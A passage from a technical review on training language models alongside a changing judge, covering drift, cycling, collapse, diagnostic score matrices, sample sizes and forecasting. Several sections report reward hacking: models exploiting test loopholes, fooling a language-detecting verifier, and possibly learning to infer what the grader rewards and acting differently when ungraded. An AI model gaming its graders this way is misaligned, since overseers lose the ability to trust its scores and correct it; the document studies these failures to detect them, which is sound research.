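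The larger change is in where the policy can go. Suppose the reward keeps pushing in one direction with gradient $g$. Against a fixed reference, the policy stops once it has moved $g/(\beta\lambda_F)$. Against a moving one, it settles into a steady speed of

$$\alpha g\,\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta+\alpha\beta\lambda_F}$$

per step. With $\eta=0.99$ and $\alpha\beta\lambda_F=0.01$, that is half its speed without any penalty. A fixed reference limits how far the policy can go, whereas a moving one limits only how fast. If the judge has a persistent bias, the moving reference will follow the policy in the wrong direction.

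Zhang and Ba's experiments avoid this danger because their rewards come from questions with known answers. Replacing the fixed reference with a moving one raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven sets of search questions from 31.2% to 34.8%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 50.3% to 52.8%. Zhang and Ba recommend $\eta=0.99$ with an update every ten steps, which averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps.

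How they computed the penalty mattered more than which reference they used. In the search experiment, using the 32 most likely next tokens instead of only the sampled one raised the average further, from 34.8% to 42.3%. A competing method also used a moving reference but penalised whole answers instead of individual tokens, and it reached only 10.6%. Zhang and Ba also needed a small KL penalty to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights.

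### How many outside labels are enough?

In the two-number model, a judge's bias $\delta$ causes a lasting error of $\delta(1-s)/s$, where $s$ is the share of the judge's pull that comes from outside labels. The error is $19\delta$ when $s$ is 5%, $9\delta$ when it is 10% and $\delta$ when it is 50%. The formula doesn't include the judge's total rate, so faster learning brings the pair to its final error sooner but doesn't reduce that error.

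Share here means influence on the judge's updates, which can differ from the share of examples. DynamicRubric normalises the rewards for separation and for agreement with rankings, then weights them equally. A small set of labels can have great influence if training repeats it often, but repetition adds no information about answers the set doesn't cover. Sarr's correction could rely on 205 random labels partly because they covered 5% of everything the policy could write. No practical set of labels covers that share of a language model's possible answers, so the labels have to follow the answers the policy gives. In production, DynamicRubric's developers refresh the ranked answers as their objectives change.

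### Choosing a starting point

Updating the judge too slowly is easier to fix than updating it too fast. A judge that learns too slowly from good labels wastes training time and may let the policy exploit old errors, but developers can still retrain it. If the judge has drifted from the truth along with the policy, developers can't correct it without an earlier copy or new outside labels. This is a reason to save every version of the judge, and to start with slow updates when the quality of its information is uncertain.

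The settings below are reasonable first choices, and the best rate for a particular run still has to come from a test.

| What the judge learns from | Starting update rate | What should hold it in place | Support for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's confidence or votes | Slow average, or a frozen copy with occasional refreshes | A fixed KL reference and a labelled set for deciding when to stop | Mixed; current votes can teach faster |
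| The policy's written verdicts | Frozen during each round, refreshed only after a test | Fixed comparisons with outside labels, and earlier copies of the judge | Stress tests and a toy simulation favour slow updates; some self-grading runs improved anyway |
| New human comparisons | Retrain each round | Pooled labels, and a policy that restarts from its original checkpoint | Experiments with small models and a simulated labeller |
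| Checkable answers | Update often, even at every step | The checker's verdicts on current answers | Several experiments; a good checker alone may do nearly as well |
| The contrast with human examples | Faster than the policy, but with damping | Weight decay or a gradient penalty, and little or no averaging of weights | Strong for GANs, limited for language models |
| Nothing, with a fixed preference rule | No updates | A KL penalty or a look-ahead method for the policy | Proofs and small games |

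## Reading the logs to tell convergence, cycling, drift and collapse apart

Training logs usually feature the judge's average score for the policy's latest answers most prominently. When the judge is learning too, this score can't show progress, because both the scale of the scores and what the judge rewards can change. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so retraining a reward model can shift all its scores without changing its preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends assessing such a model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it produces.

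The same problem arises when two populations of robots evolve against each other. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, evolved simulated predators and prey for 150,000 generations and scored the predators by how quickly they caught the prey. The predators' score against prey of their own generation fell during the run and ended at about 0.25. But the final predators scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, so they had become much better hunters while the prey had improved faster.

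### What to record

Developers can record six other measurements at every checkpoint.

| Measurement | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| True quality on held-out outside labels | Whether the answers are better | Differences smaller than the noise, and kinds of prompt the set leaves out |
| Each judge's agreement with outside labels | Whether the judge is improving | Errors on answers unlike the labelled ones |
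| Scores from a frozen early judge | Change on a fixed scale | Flaws in the early judge that the policy exploits |
| KL divergence from the starting policy | How far the policy has moved | Whether the move helped |
| Entropy | How varied the policy's choices are | Whether the text makes sense |
| Answer length and diversity | Shortcuts, swings and repeated answers | Changes in content that leave both the same |

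Outside labels are the closest available measure of true quality, but they contain errors too. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people independently judged whether an agent had followed its written policy. They agreed on 65% of cases, and on 74% after a meeting to clarify the criterion. If both made random mistakes equally often, 74% agreement would mean each was wrong about 15% of the time. Errors at that rate shrink a true difference of 3 percentage points to about 2.1 and more than double the number of items needed to detect it.

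Developers need two sets of answers to measure a judge's agreement with outside labels. One stays fixed so that successive judges can be compared. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) used 482 human-labelled interactions as its fixed set, and agreement on accuracy rose from 81.5% to 90.5% over six versions of the judge. The developers revised the judge by studying where it disagreed with human labels. If those disagreements came from the same 482 interactions, part of the gain may come from fitting the judge to that set.

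Developers also need labels on a sample of the current policy's answers. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, warns that a judge that does well on the fixed set can still fail on the outputs that training drives the policy towards. *J-Zero* (2026), which trains a task-setter, a solver and a judge together, uses a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a cheaper substitute for these labels. At every iteration, Claude compares the answers in the pairs that train the judge. For one of the two kinds of pair, it agreed with the loop's own label more than 60% of the time throughout, excluding ties. That is better than chance, but many of the labels could still be wrong.

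A frozen early judge takes little compute to run and scores every policy on the same scale. A policy trained only against later judges can still exploit the early one, because the later judges may have kept its flaws. A rise in the early judge's score is therefore good evidence of progress only if held-out quality rises too.

KL divergence, entropy and length can be measured without labels, and they often change before accuracy measurably does. In Batjargal and Tomuro's programming experiment, KL divergence and length changed clearly, while accuracy differed by a few problems. Entropy is harder to interpret because it should fall when a policy learns the single right answer to a question, and it can be high after a collapse. In one run, majority voting led a model to write near-random text before giving the same final answer each time. The share of different prompts that received the same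 final answer would have been a better warning in that run.

### Scoring every policy with every judge

The main tool for telling the patterns apart is a matrix of scores for every pairing of policy and judge. Developers save both at regular intervals, have every saved policy answer the same prompts, and score all the answers with every saved judge. With 20 checkpoints of each and 500 prompts, this takes 10,000 answers and 200,000 scores. If one model both answers and grades, each checkpoint supplies both a row and a column.

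The judges use different scales, so raw scores aren't comparable across columns. A better entry is the percentage of prompts on which the judge scores the policy's answer above the starting policy's answer. Shifting or stretching all of a judge's scores leaves this percentage unchanged.

Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, built such a matrix for a GAN that produced images of house numbers. They saved 20 generators and 20 discriminators from one run and counted how often each discriminator misclassified generated and real images. A generator's average success against all the discriminators tracked training progress about as well as a standard measure of image quality. A chess-style rating, which gives more credit for beating a strong opponent, still worked when they left out matches between checkpoints far apart in training, so developers may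 be able to skip those matches.

The following invented numbers show what each pattern looks like. Policy $P_t$ was trained against judge $J_t$, and the last column gives $P_t$'s win rate over the starting policy according to outside labels.

| Run | Policy | $J_1$ | $J_2$ | $J_3$ | $J_4$ | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converging | $P_1$ | 60 | 58 | 57 | 57 | 58 |
| | $P_2$ | 68 | 66 | 65 | 65 | 64 |
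| | $P_3$ | 71 | 70 | 69 | 69 | 67 |
| | $P_4$ | 72 | 71 | 70 | 70 | 68 |
| Cycling | $P_1$ | 70 | 45 | 57 | 69 | 60 |
| | $P_2$ | 56 | 70 | 44 | 57 | 61 |
| | $P_3$ | 45 | 57 | 70 | 44 | 60 |
| | $P_4$ | 69 | 44 | 58 | 70 | 60 |
| Drifting | $P_1$ | 66 | 62 | 57 | 52 | 62 |
| | $P_2$ | 63 | 70 | 66 | 61 | 60 |
| | $P_3$ | 57 | 66 | 74 | 71 | 55 |
| | $P_4$ | 50 | 60 | 71 | 78 | 49 |

In the converging run, all four judges rank the policies in the same order, and the later rows and columns are nearly identical. In the cycling run, $P_1$ scores 45 under $J_2$, 57 under $J_3$ and 69 under $J_4$, so an old policy regains its rank as the judges change. The diagonal entries, which give each policy's score under its own judge, stay at 70, so someone who saw only those entries would think the run had converged.

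In the drifting run, every judge gives its highest score to the policy that trained against it. The diagonal scores rise from 66 to 78 while the outside labels fall from 62 to 49, and no old policy regains its rank. To measure how closely the policy and judge have adapted to each other, developers can subtract each column's average from its diagonal entry and average the results. This gives about 0 for the converging run, 12 for the cycling run and 8 for the drifting run.

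The judges' columns alone aren't enough to rule out drift; the outside labels are also needed. If the policy exploits a flaw that all four judges share, their scores will look like those of the converging run while true quality falls. Judges from a separate run are less likely to share the flaw. Simione and Nolfi similarly describe using opponents from other runs as a validation set.

They also used a matrix to compare training methods. With an ordinary algorithm, later robots did not do significantly better than earlier ones against the final opponents. They did for much of the run when the algorithm discarded robots whose gains held only against some opponents. Each method had only five runs, so the test could have missed slow progress.

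A matrix also reveals little about variety. Olsson and colleagues note that a generator with low diversity can do well because the discriminators judge one sample at a time. On a simple task that the generator mastered, the later discriminators stopped giving useful verdicts, but a discriminator trained against ten past generators remained useful. Adding such a judge to the matrix may help.

### Direct play between policy checkpoints

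A score may rise and fall because the judge becomes more lenient and then stricter, even while the policy steadily improves. To check this, developers can directly compare answers from earlier and later policies, using the same outside labels or the same fixed judge for every pair. If $P_2$ beats $P_1$ and $P_3$ beats both, the policy is probably improving and the score is probably swinging because the judge's scale is shifting. If $P_1$ beats $P_3$, or $P_4$ only ties with $P_1$ and writes the same kind of answer, the policy itself is probably cycling.

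When a cycle has little effect on true quality, the win rates for all the pairs may be near 50%. Telling whether the policy has returned to earlier behaviour then requires checking the length and content of its outputs. With 400 independent comparisons, a win rate of 55% is two standard errors above 50%.

Counting how many opponents each checkpoint beats doesn't show which of two checkpoints would win in direct play. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) gives the example of a strategy that beats 499 of 500 opponents but loses to another that beats only 498. The paper uses a *dominance tournament*, which keeps a list of champions and adds a new one only if it beats every champion already on it. If the list keeps growing late in the run, that is evidence against cycling.

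### How many items a comparison needs

Suppose one checkpoint gets 70% of held-out items right and another gets 67%. If developers score each on its own $n$ independent items, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30+0.67\times0.33}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.431}{n}}.$$

A difference of 0.03 equals two standard errors when $n = 4\times0.431/0.03^2$, or about 1,900 items per checkpoint. Even then, sampling noise would hide a true difference of 0.03 about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,800 items, by the formula in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

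Scoring both checkpoints on the same items usually reduces the number, because items that both get right or both get wrong add no noise to the comparison. If the outcomes differ on a share $d$ of items, two standard errors require

$$n=\frac{4\,(d-0.03^2)}{0.03^2}.$$

With $d=15\%$, that is about 660 items. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes the standard test for such data, McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which the two models differ.

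Related items carry less information than independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual estimate. Its 9,622 questions therefore carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The same correction applies when a test set contains several answers to one prompt or several turns of one conversation.

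Sampling more answers per item can help if checking them takes little work. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Developers can also check the whole procedure with a null test, which compares two sets of samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this test.

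Twenty checkpoints form 190 pairs. If all the checkpoints were equally good, a 5% error rate would still produce nine or ten false differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore combines paired scoring with a correction for the number of comparisons.

### When a policy depends on its training partner

An audit from October 2026 shows how much a policy's score can depend on the partner it trained with. Some AI agents consult a *skill bank*, a library of written instructions, during a task, and several recent methods update the policy and the bank together. Developers normally test the resulting pair unchanged. In the audit, called CODA, Feng, Wang and colleagues (*Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, 2026) kept the policy fixed and reworded the skills, made them incomplete or made them misleading.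 The table gives success rates in per cent for four methods in six settings.

| Method and benchmark | Original bank | Reworded | Incomplete | Misleading | No skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, ALFWorld | 88.8 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 74.5 |
| SkillRL, WebShop | 52.4 | 51.5 | 47.4 | 51.7 | 45.9 |
| ReSkill, ScienceWorld | 50.3 | 39.4 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 34.2 |
| ReSkill, ALFWorld | 76.9 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 63.3 |
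| Evolving-RL, Mind2Web | 25.2 | 23.2 | 20.3 | 20.4 | 15.8 |
| ARISE, AMC23 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 |

The worst result in each setting was 5 to 13 points below the original pair's, erasing 52–93% of the bank's gain. In three settings, rewording did more damage than removing steps or giving wrong advice. Taking the lowest of three noisy averages exaggerates the drop a little, but noise doesn't explain the whole effect. Rewording changed the outcome of 13–23% of tasks, compared with 6–8% when Feng and colleagues ran the same pair twice.

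They also tested earlier policy checkpoints with the final bank and its altered versions, which is like filling in a few columns of the matrix. In five of the six settings, at least one way of altering the skills became significantly more damaging as training went on.

A policy reads its skill bank while it works, so a changed bank can mislead it directly, but a deployed policy normally runs without its judge. These drops therefore don't predict what would happen to a policy whose judge changed after training. The method of holding one partner fixed and varying the other still applies to judges, since testing only the final pair can't separate general skill from adaptation to the partner. For a judge with a written rubric, developers could reword the rubric without changing its meaning and check whether the policies still rank in the same order.

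### When to stop

How often to test depends on which failure the test should catch. A collapse from 70% to 50% accuracy reaches two standard errors with only 46 items per checkpoint, so developers can check for collapse often. Detecting slow drift requires the large set, which they can run at longer intervals.

Frequent testing also causes false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a common way of monitoring a judge, which is to repeat a test at the 5% level after every new observation. This raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of fair bets against the hypothesis that the judge is unchanged, with an alarm if the starting capital grows 20-fold. If the judge is unchanged, the chance of that ever happening is at most 5%, however often anyone looks. The bets use the current judge's scores on a fixed set of human-labelled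 answers, so a change in the policy can't trigger the alarm. The method detected a silent change of model version in all 60 runs. In a coupled loop the judge is supposed to change, so developers would also have to check whether its agreement with the labels rose or fell.

For a small number of planned tests, a stricter threshold is enough to limit false alarms. With ten tests, requiring 2.8 standard errors instead of 2 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5% or less. The comparison should be with a checkpoint chosen in advance or with the best one so far. The best one should first be scored again on fresh items, because its original score was probably inflated by luck.

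Repeatedly selecting checkpoints on one held-out set makes the set less reliable for the same reason. If 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70% and their scores have independent errors of about one point, the highest score will be about 72%. The problem is worse if developers also use the set to choose learning rates and judges. They should keep a separate set for evaluating the final model and replace the working set from time to time. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a system that renews its labelled sets from regular audits. Human reviewers label conversations without seeing the judge's verdict, and a second reviewer settles disagreements. An error that the judge and the first reviewer share would still enter the set.

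When the logs suggest that a judge is causing the problem, a short *fork test* can compare it with an alternative. *RHyVE* (2026) copies one checkpoint, trains each copy briefly under a different reward, and compares the copies on a common measure. Because the copies start from the same checkpoint, earlier training can't explain differences between them. But a short test can favour a frozen judge that would fall behind in a longer run.

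| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's score jumps while held-out quality, KL divergence and length hardly change | A new scale | Score the same old answers with the old and new judges | Continue |
| The judge's score rises while held-out quality stays flat | Overoptimisation or early drift | Label current answers and check the judge against them | Pause the policy if agreement has fallen |
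| Each judge scores its own partner highest while held-out quality falls | Drift | Fork the last good checkpoint and compare an earlier judge with the current one | Stop when the fall passes the preset threshold |
| Length or style swings, and old policies regain rank | Cycling | Direct play between checkpoints from different parts of the swing | Stop if a full turn brings no gain in held-out quality, then add damping |
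| The score and KL divergence jump together, and different prompts receive the same answer | Collapse | Read a sample of answers and check whether all attempts at a prompt earn the same reward | Stop at once and return to a checkpoint from before the jump |
| All measurements level off | Convergence, possibly at a poor resting point | Compare with the starting policy on unused outside labels | Stop, and change the judge's information if quality is poor |

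## How much can be predicted before the run

Before running a coupled loop, a developer would like to know whether it will settle, where it will settle, and how the finished model will behave in situations that training never covered. The last question concerns *inner alignment*, which is whether the goals a trained model pursues match the objective that training rewarded. A model can earn top scores because it has learned to write good answers, or because it has learned to produce whatever the judge scores highly, which happened to be good answers during training. These two models behave differently only when the judge is absent or has changed.

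### The case against prediction

With a fixed judge, one can assess inner alignment by comparing the model's behaviour in new situations with what the judge would reward there. A judge that changes during training provides no single standard for this comparison, because every version of it has shaped the policy's weights and no one version, including the last, is the objective that produced the model. Suppose the early versions rewarded long answers and the later ones rewarded candour. The final model may have learned to be candid, to be candid at length, or to look for clues in the prompt about what its grader rewards, and its score under the last judge may be the same in each case.

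The end state can also depend on chance, even when the grader never changes. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 runs in which Qwen3 models learned to program against tests with a loophole. In one version, the model could write the function that tested its own solution. The onset of cheating was the first step at which at least half the sampled solutions exploited the loophole. Runs that differed only in their random seed varied so much that the median onset of five runs differed from that of another five runs of the same recipe by 24% on average. The order of the problems also affected the onset, and models that cheated more at the start didn't always reach it sooner.

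In a coupled loop, such accidents can also last because the policy's early answers become the judge's training data. Some may be irreversible. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, policies that had overoptimised once didn't recover under a better judge. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a similar problem for behaviour that is beneficial only with practice: if the model stops attempting it too early, it gets no more practice and the collapse is permanent.

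Fu and colleagues prove that the starting model's influence fades in a self-rewarding loop, but their proof doesn't rule out such accidents. It covers only confidence, and it assumes that the model's top answer keeps a minimum lead over the runner-up throughout the run. This excludes the near-ties where an early error could matter most.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) examines near-ties in reward. If no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the value of the best policy changes by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma<1$ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. No such bound applies to the change in the best policy itself. Suppose a judge gives two kinds of answer 0.80 each, so any mixture of them is optimal. If retraining moves the scores to 0.801 and 0.799, the only optimal policy always gives the first kind, and if the next retraining reverses the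 scores, it always gives the second. Such ties are common in reasoning tasks, because a judge that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to every line of reasoning that reaches it.

Xu proves that a bonus for randomness (entropy regularisation) makes the best policy change smoothly again, but somewhat reduces the reward it earns. A larger weight on the bonus makes the change smoother. When two answers' scores differ by 0.002, a weight of 0.001 gives the better answer a probability of 88%, and a weight of 0.1 gives it 50.5%. However, these results describe the best policy for each reward. A real run takes a limited number of steps from its current policy, so it may not jump when the best policy does.

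The stability theorems for GANs don't settle the matter either, since they assume a nearby resting point that a large network need not have.

### The case for prediction

A forecast can be useful even if it predicts only whether training will improve a model or make it worse. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) study this question for training against an unreliable checker in *Rate or Fate?*. Their answer depends on the sign of $a-b$ (Youden's index), where $a$ is the probability that the checker accepts a right answer and $b$ is the probability that it accepts a wrong one.

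They treat each prompt as a choice between right and wrong answers, with probability $p$ of a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the sampled answers and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. After this step, a right answer is ahead of a wrong one by $(a-b)/\sigma$ on average. In the simplest version of the model, with learning rate $\eta$, this gives

$$\dot p=-\eta\,\frac{a-b}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

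One factor of $p(1-p)$ appears because the update needs both right and wrong answers to compare, and the other because a probability near 0 or 1 responds weakly to a change in the weights. Everything on the right-hand side except $a-b$ is positive, so the share of wrong answers falls toward zero if $a>b$ and rises toward one if $a<b$. If $a=b$, $p$ doesn't change on average. Noise therefore affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, as long as $a>b$. With a KL penalty, the model stops short of these extremes and settles somewhat above the reference model's accuracy if $a>b$ and somewhat below it if $a<b$.

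To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 programming problems and randomly flipped test verdicts at chosen rates. They ran each condition five times for 1,410 steps, without a KL penalty. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The last column below shows the initial learning speed, relative to training with a perfect checker, that the formula predicts for a model with that accuracy on every problem.

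| Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | $a-b$ | Accuracy after training | Change in points | Initial speed from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 | −0.07 |

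The formula predicted the sign correctly, but it was less accurate about the speed. With $a-b=-0.1$ it predicts a slow decline, but the model lost nearly all its accuracy. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model writes longer answers, which the software cuts off and marks as wrong, so the real index may have been lower than the one they set.

Of the two runs at 0.3, the one in which the checker never rejected a right answer did worse, yet the paper cites both as support for its result that errors vanish faster without such rejections. That result applies only once wrong answers have become rare, and the initial speeds in the table better explain why that run did worse. The experiments also do not show that noisy and clean rewards lead to the same final accuracy, because training stopped while the runs were still far apart.

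Small pilot runs can help predict when a model will start cheating. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that stores, for each problem, the probabilities that the model will solve it correctly, cheat or do anything else. At each step, the simulator draws solutions from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities for all problems using influences between problems learned from real runs. Cheating on one problem can therefore make cheating on others more likely. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and forecast the onset of cheating in eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. The median forecast was off by 11%, less than half the error from five real runs of the target recipe.

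They then used the simulator to choose four new problem orders before training on them. On average, cheating became dominant 97% later with these orders than with four ordinary ones. The timing in any single run still depended on chance, but the distribution of times across runs was predictable. Forecasting was easier here because the grader was fixed, the loophole was known and the problems were the same as in the pilot runs.

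Theory gives stronger predictions when a policy plays against itself under a fixed preference rule. Several methods provably reach the equilibrium of the penalised game, at least with tabular policies.

### When the judge's errors change during the run

Rad and colleagues note that $a$ and $b$ may drift as the policy and judge change together. Their equation still gives the direction of learning at each moment, but they leave the combined dynamics to future work. Predicting the outcome then also requires forecasting the judge's errors.

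Those errors can change a lot even if nobody retrains the judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. So $a-b$ is positive only if the verifier accepts more than 32% of the weak model's right answers and more than 83% of the stronger model's. On the hardest quarter of problems, it accepted only 51% of right answers. If it also rejected only 17% of wrong answers there, $a-b$ would be $-0.32$.

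Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are worse than random ones. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and rejects all wrong ones, except those that use a trick that always passes. If half the policy's answers are right and 0.1% of its output uses the trick, the index starts at about 0.90. The trick can still spread, because it gets a reward of 1 while a right answer gets 0.9 on average. Once every wrong answer uses the trick, the index is $-0.1$.

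A run can also improve after a bad start. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used a verifier that rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. The models learned to get around the rule and then improved.

With majority voting, the index for each prompt depends on the policy's own answers. If the right answer is the most common, the vote accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, so the index is 1. If a wrong answer is the most common, the vote rejects every right answer and accepts some wrong ones, so the index is negative. The policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt can change the most common answer to another. The sign of the index measured before the run can therefore change during it.

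Retraining on current answers can also damage a judge in a predictable way. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider a verifier for one of two requirements. Say an answer must be factual and well formatted, and the verifier is meant to check facts. Developers test it on the policy's latest answers by how well it separates overall successes from failures, and they refresh it when that score drops. If a share $q$ of the failures are factual but badly formatted, the test score is

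$$(1-q)A_{\mathrm{own}}+qA_{\mathrm{cross}},$$

where $A_{\mathrm{own}}$ measures how well the verifier separates successes from factual failures and $A_{\mathrm{cross}}$ how well it separates them from the purely formatting failures. A good fact-checker might have values of 0.9 and 0.5, and a poor one that reacts to formatting 0.6 and 0.8. Once the policy has learned its facts and more than half the remaining failures concern format, the test prefers the poor fact-checker.

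Cieślak and Łubiński registered their predictions before a study of heart recordings. As they predicted, acting on the test made the verifier worse at its own task. Keeping examples of the failures it was meant to catch prevented the damage. The predictions were about a judge that learns from a policy's output, but the study didn't involve a language model.

### Fitted curves and forecasts

A curve drawn through a finished run describes that run. It becomes a forecast only if its parameters come from elsewhere or from the early part of the run. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, offer a model of a coupled loop that could do either. A language model writes several answers, grades them and trains on the one that comes out best. The *solver* is the model answering once, and the *verifier*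 is the same model choosing among its answers. Sun and colleagues measure both by uncertainty, the negative log-probability the model gives to the answer in question, and assume that the gap between them drives the improvement:

$$\dot U_s=-c_s\,k\,(U_s-U_v-g),\qquad \dot U_v=-c_v\,k\,(U_s-U_v-g).$$

$U_s$ and $U_v$ are the uncertainties of the solver and verifier, $c_s$ and $c_v$ are their speeds, with $c_s>c_v$, $k$ sets the strength of the effect, and $g$ is the gap between the uncertainties at which progress stops. The gap shrinks exponentially toward $g$. Because $c_vU_s-c_sU_v$ stays constant, the starting values determine where the loop ends, as in the two-number model of an agreeing pair.

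The predicted end point is sensitive to the speeds. If $g$ is zero, the solver's uncertainty starts at 60 and the verifier's at 40, and the solver's falls twice as fast, both end at 20. If the solver's falls 1.8 times as fast, both end at 15.

Exponential curves fitted the uncertainties of Phi-4-mini well, with $R^2$ above 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit), but these fits used all ten rounds, so they weren't forecasts. Sun and colleagues suggest fitting the first few rounds to decide how long to train, which would forecast the model's confidence rather than its accuracy. For most of their models, falling uncertainty went closely with rising accuracy, but for Phi-3.5-mini on the MATH problems the correlation between uncertainty and accuracy was slightly positive. An exponential approach to a limit also can't reverse direction, so a curve fitted to the early rise in the majority-vote runs that later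 collapsed would have predicted a plateau.

One tested prediction about where the loop ends is that a fixed amount of outside data helps equally whenever it arrives. The outside data were answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. In three of four combinations of model and problem set, timing changed the final accuracy by about a point or less, but the outside data made little difference on average in those three. Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, which gained the most, reached 49.2% without outside data, 53.5% with them in the first round and 51.3% with them in the eighth, so late data brought about half the benefit.

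Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, model the average reward as a damped spring, with a fixed reward and an assumed stable resting point. Their curves fit the training rewards of three models with $R^2$ of at least 0.91, again after the fact. One prediction held approximately in the real runs: the number of answers sampled per prompt hardly changes the average path. A more relevant one for coupled loops concerns delay. Training should become unstable when

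$$K\eta T>1-\mu,$$

where $K$ is the strength of the pull towards the resting point, $\eta$ the learning rate, $T$ the number of steps between refreshes of the policy that writes the answers, and $\mu$ the momentum. With $\mu=0.9$ and a refresh every ten steps, $K\eta$ has to stay below 0.01. Ghosh and colleagues confirmed this limit in a toy problem, not in a language model.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) study a coupled loop in which rewards come from the model's own confidence or votes. They find that accuracy first rises and then falls, and that the timing depends more on the starting model than on engineering choices. They therefore use the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from training on true answers. They also find that small training sets prevent the collapse, so the starting model can't be the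 whole explanation.

| Study | Does the judge change? | What it predicts | How the prediction was checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | No | Improvement or decline | New language-model runs; the sign held |
| Deng and colleagues | No | When cheating takes over | Held-out recipes on a larger model |
| Ghosh and colleagues | No | The reward curve and a stability limit | A fit for the curve, a toy problem for the limit |
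| Sun and colleagues | Yes | Uncertainty, and the effect of timing | A fit for uncertainty; new runs for timing, with mixed results |
| He and colleagues | Yes | Gains in a separate run on true answers | Comparison with those gains |
| Cieślak and Łubiński | Yes | Damage from refreshing a verifier | Registered in advance, on heart recordings |

None of these studies predicts when a language model trained alongside its judge will turn, cycle or settle at a given quality and then tests the prediction on a new run.

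### What each side would have to show

That test could follow Deng and colleagues' method. Developers would fit a simulator to small coupled runs, then publish a range for the turning point and for held-out quality before starting the large runs. The recipes should vary in how fast the judge learns, since the forecast is meant to help choose that setting, and should include some that the simulator predicts will fail. Each recipe should be run with several seeds, and the 80% ranges should contain the result about 80% of the time. The forecast should also beat a simple rule, such as assuming that the large run's turning point will come at the same step as in the small runs.

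Showing that runs differ is not enough to show that their history makes them unpredictable. One test is to make two copies of the policy and judge pair from a checkpoint, train them on the same batches in different orders, and then train both pairs for a long time on the same batches in the same order. If the pairs become similar again, the effects of early accidents fade. If they stay different across many seeds, and no early measurement predicts which way a run will go, history does limit what can be predicted. The result may depend on the loop, since in the two-number model of an agreeing pair, the effects of early accidents fade only if there are outside labels.

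### Why a score is the easier thing to predict

In the experiment with the verifier that rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo, another language model, learned to insert repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. A forecast that both models would get past the verifier would have been right about the reward but would not have predicted the behavior each model learned.

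Xu's near-ties have the same effect. When two kinds of answer score 0.801 and 0.799, a forecaster can be almost certain of the final score without knowing which kind of answer the model will give. Even if the choice makes no difference on the training prompts, it can matter elsewhere, for example if one kind reaches the right result by sound reasoning and the other by a shortcut. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that local shortcuts can develop into broader, strategic misalignment.

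A moving judge may or may not make this problem worse. If each version of the judge has different quirks and outside labels keep every version roughly accurate, a policy that exploits one version's quirks gains for only a few rounds, while good answers score well throughout. But a policy that can infer from the prompt what its grader rewards would also score well under every version. Its training curve could be identical to that of a policy that gives good answers.

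To tell them apart, developers would have to predict how the model will behave in specific situations that training left out, then test those predictions. For example, they could tell the model that nobody will grade its answer, or describe a grader with the opposite preferences, and compare its answers with those of models that reached the same score under a fixed judge.
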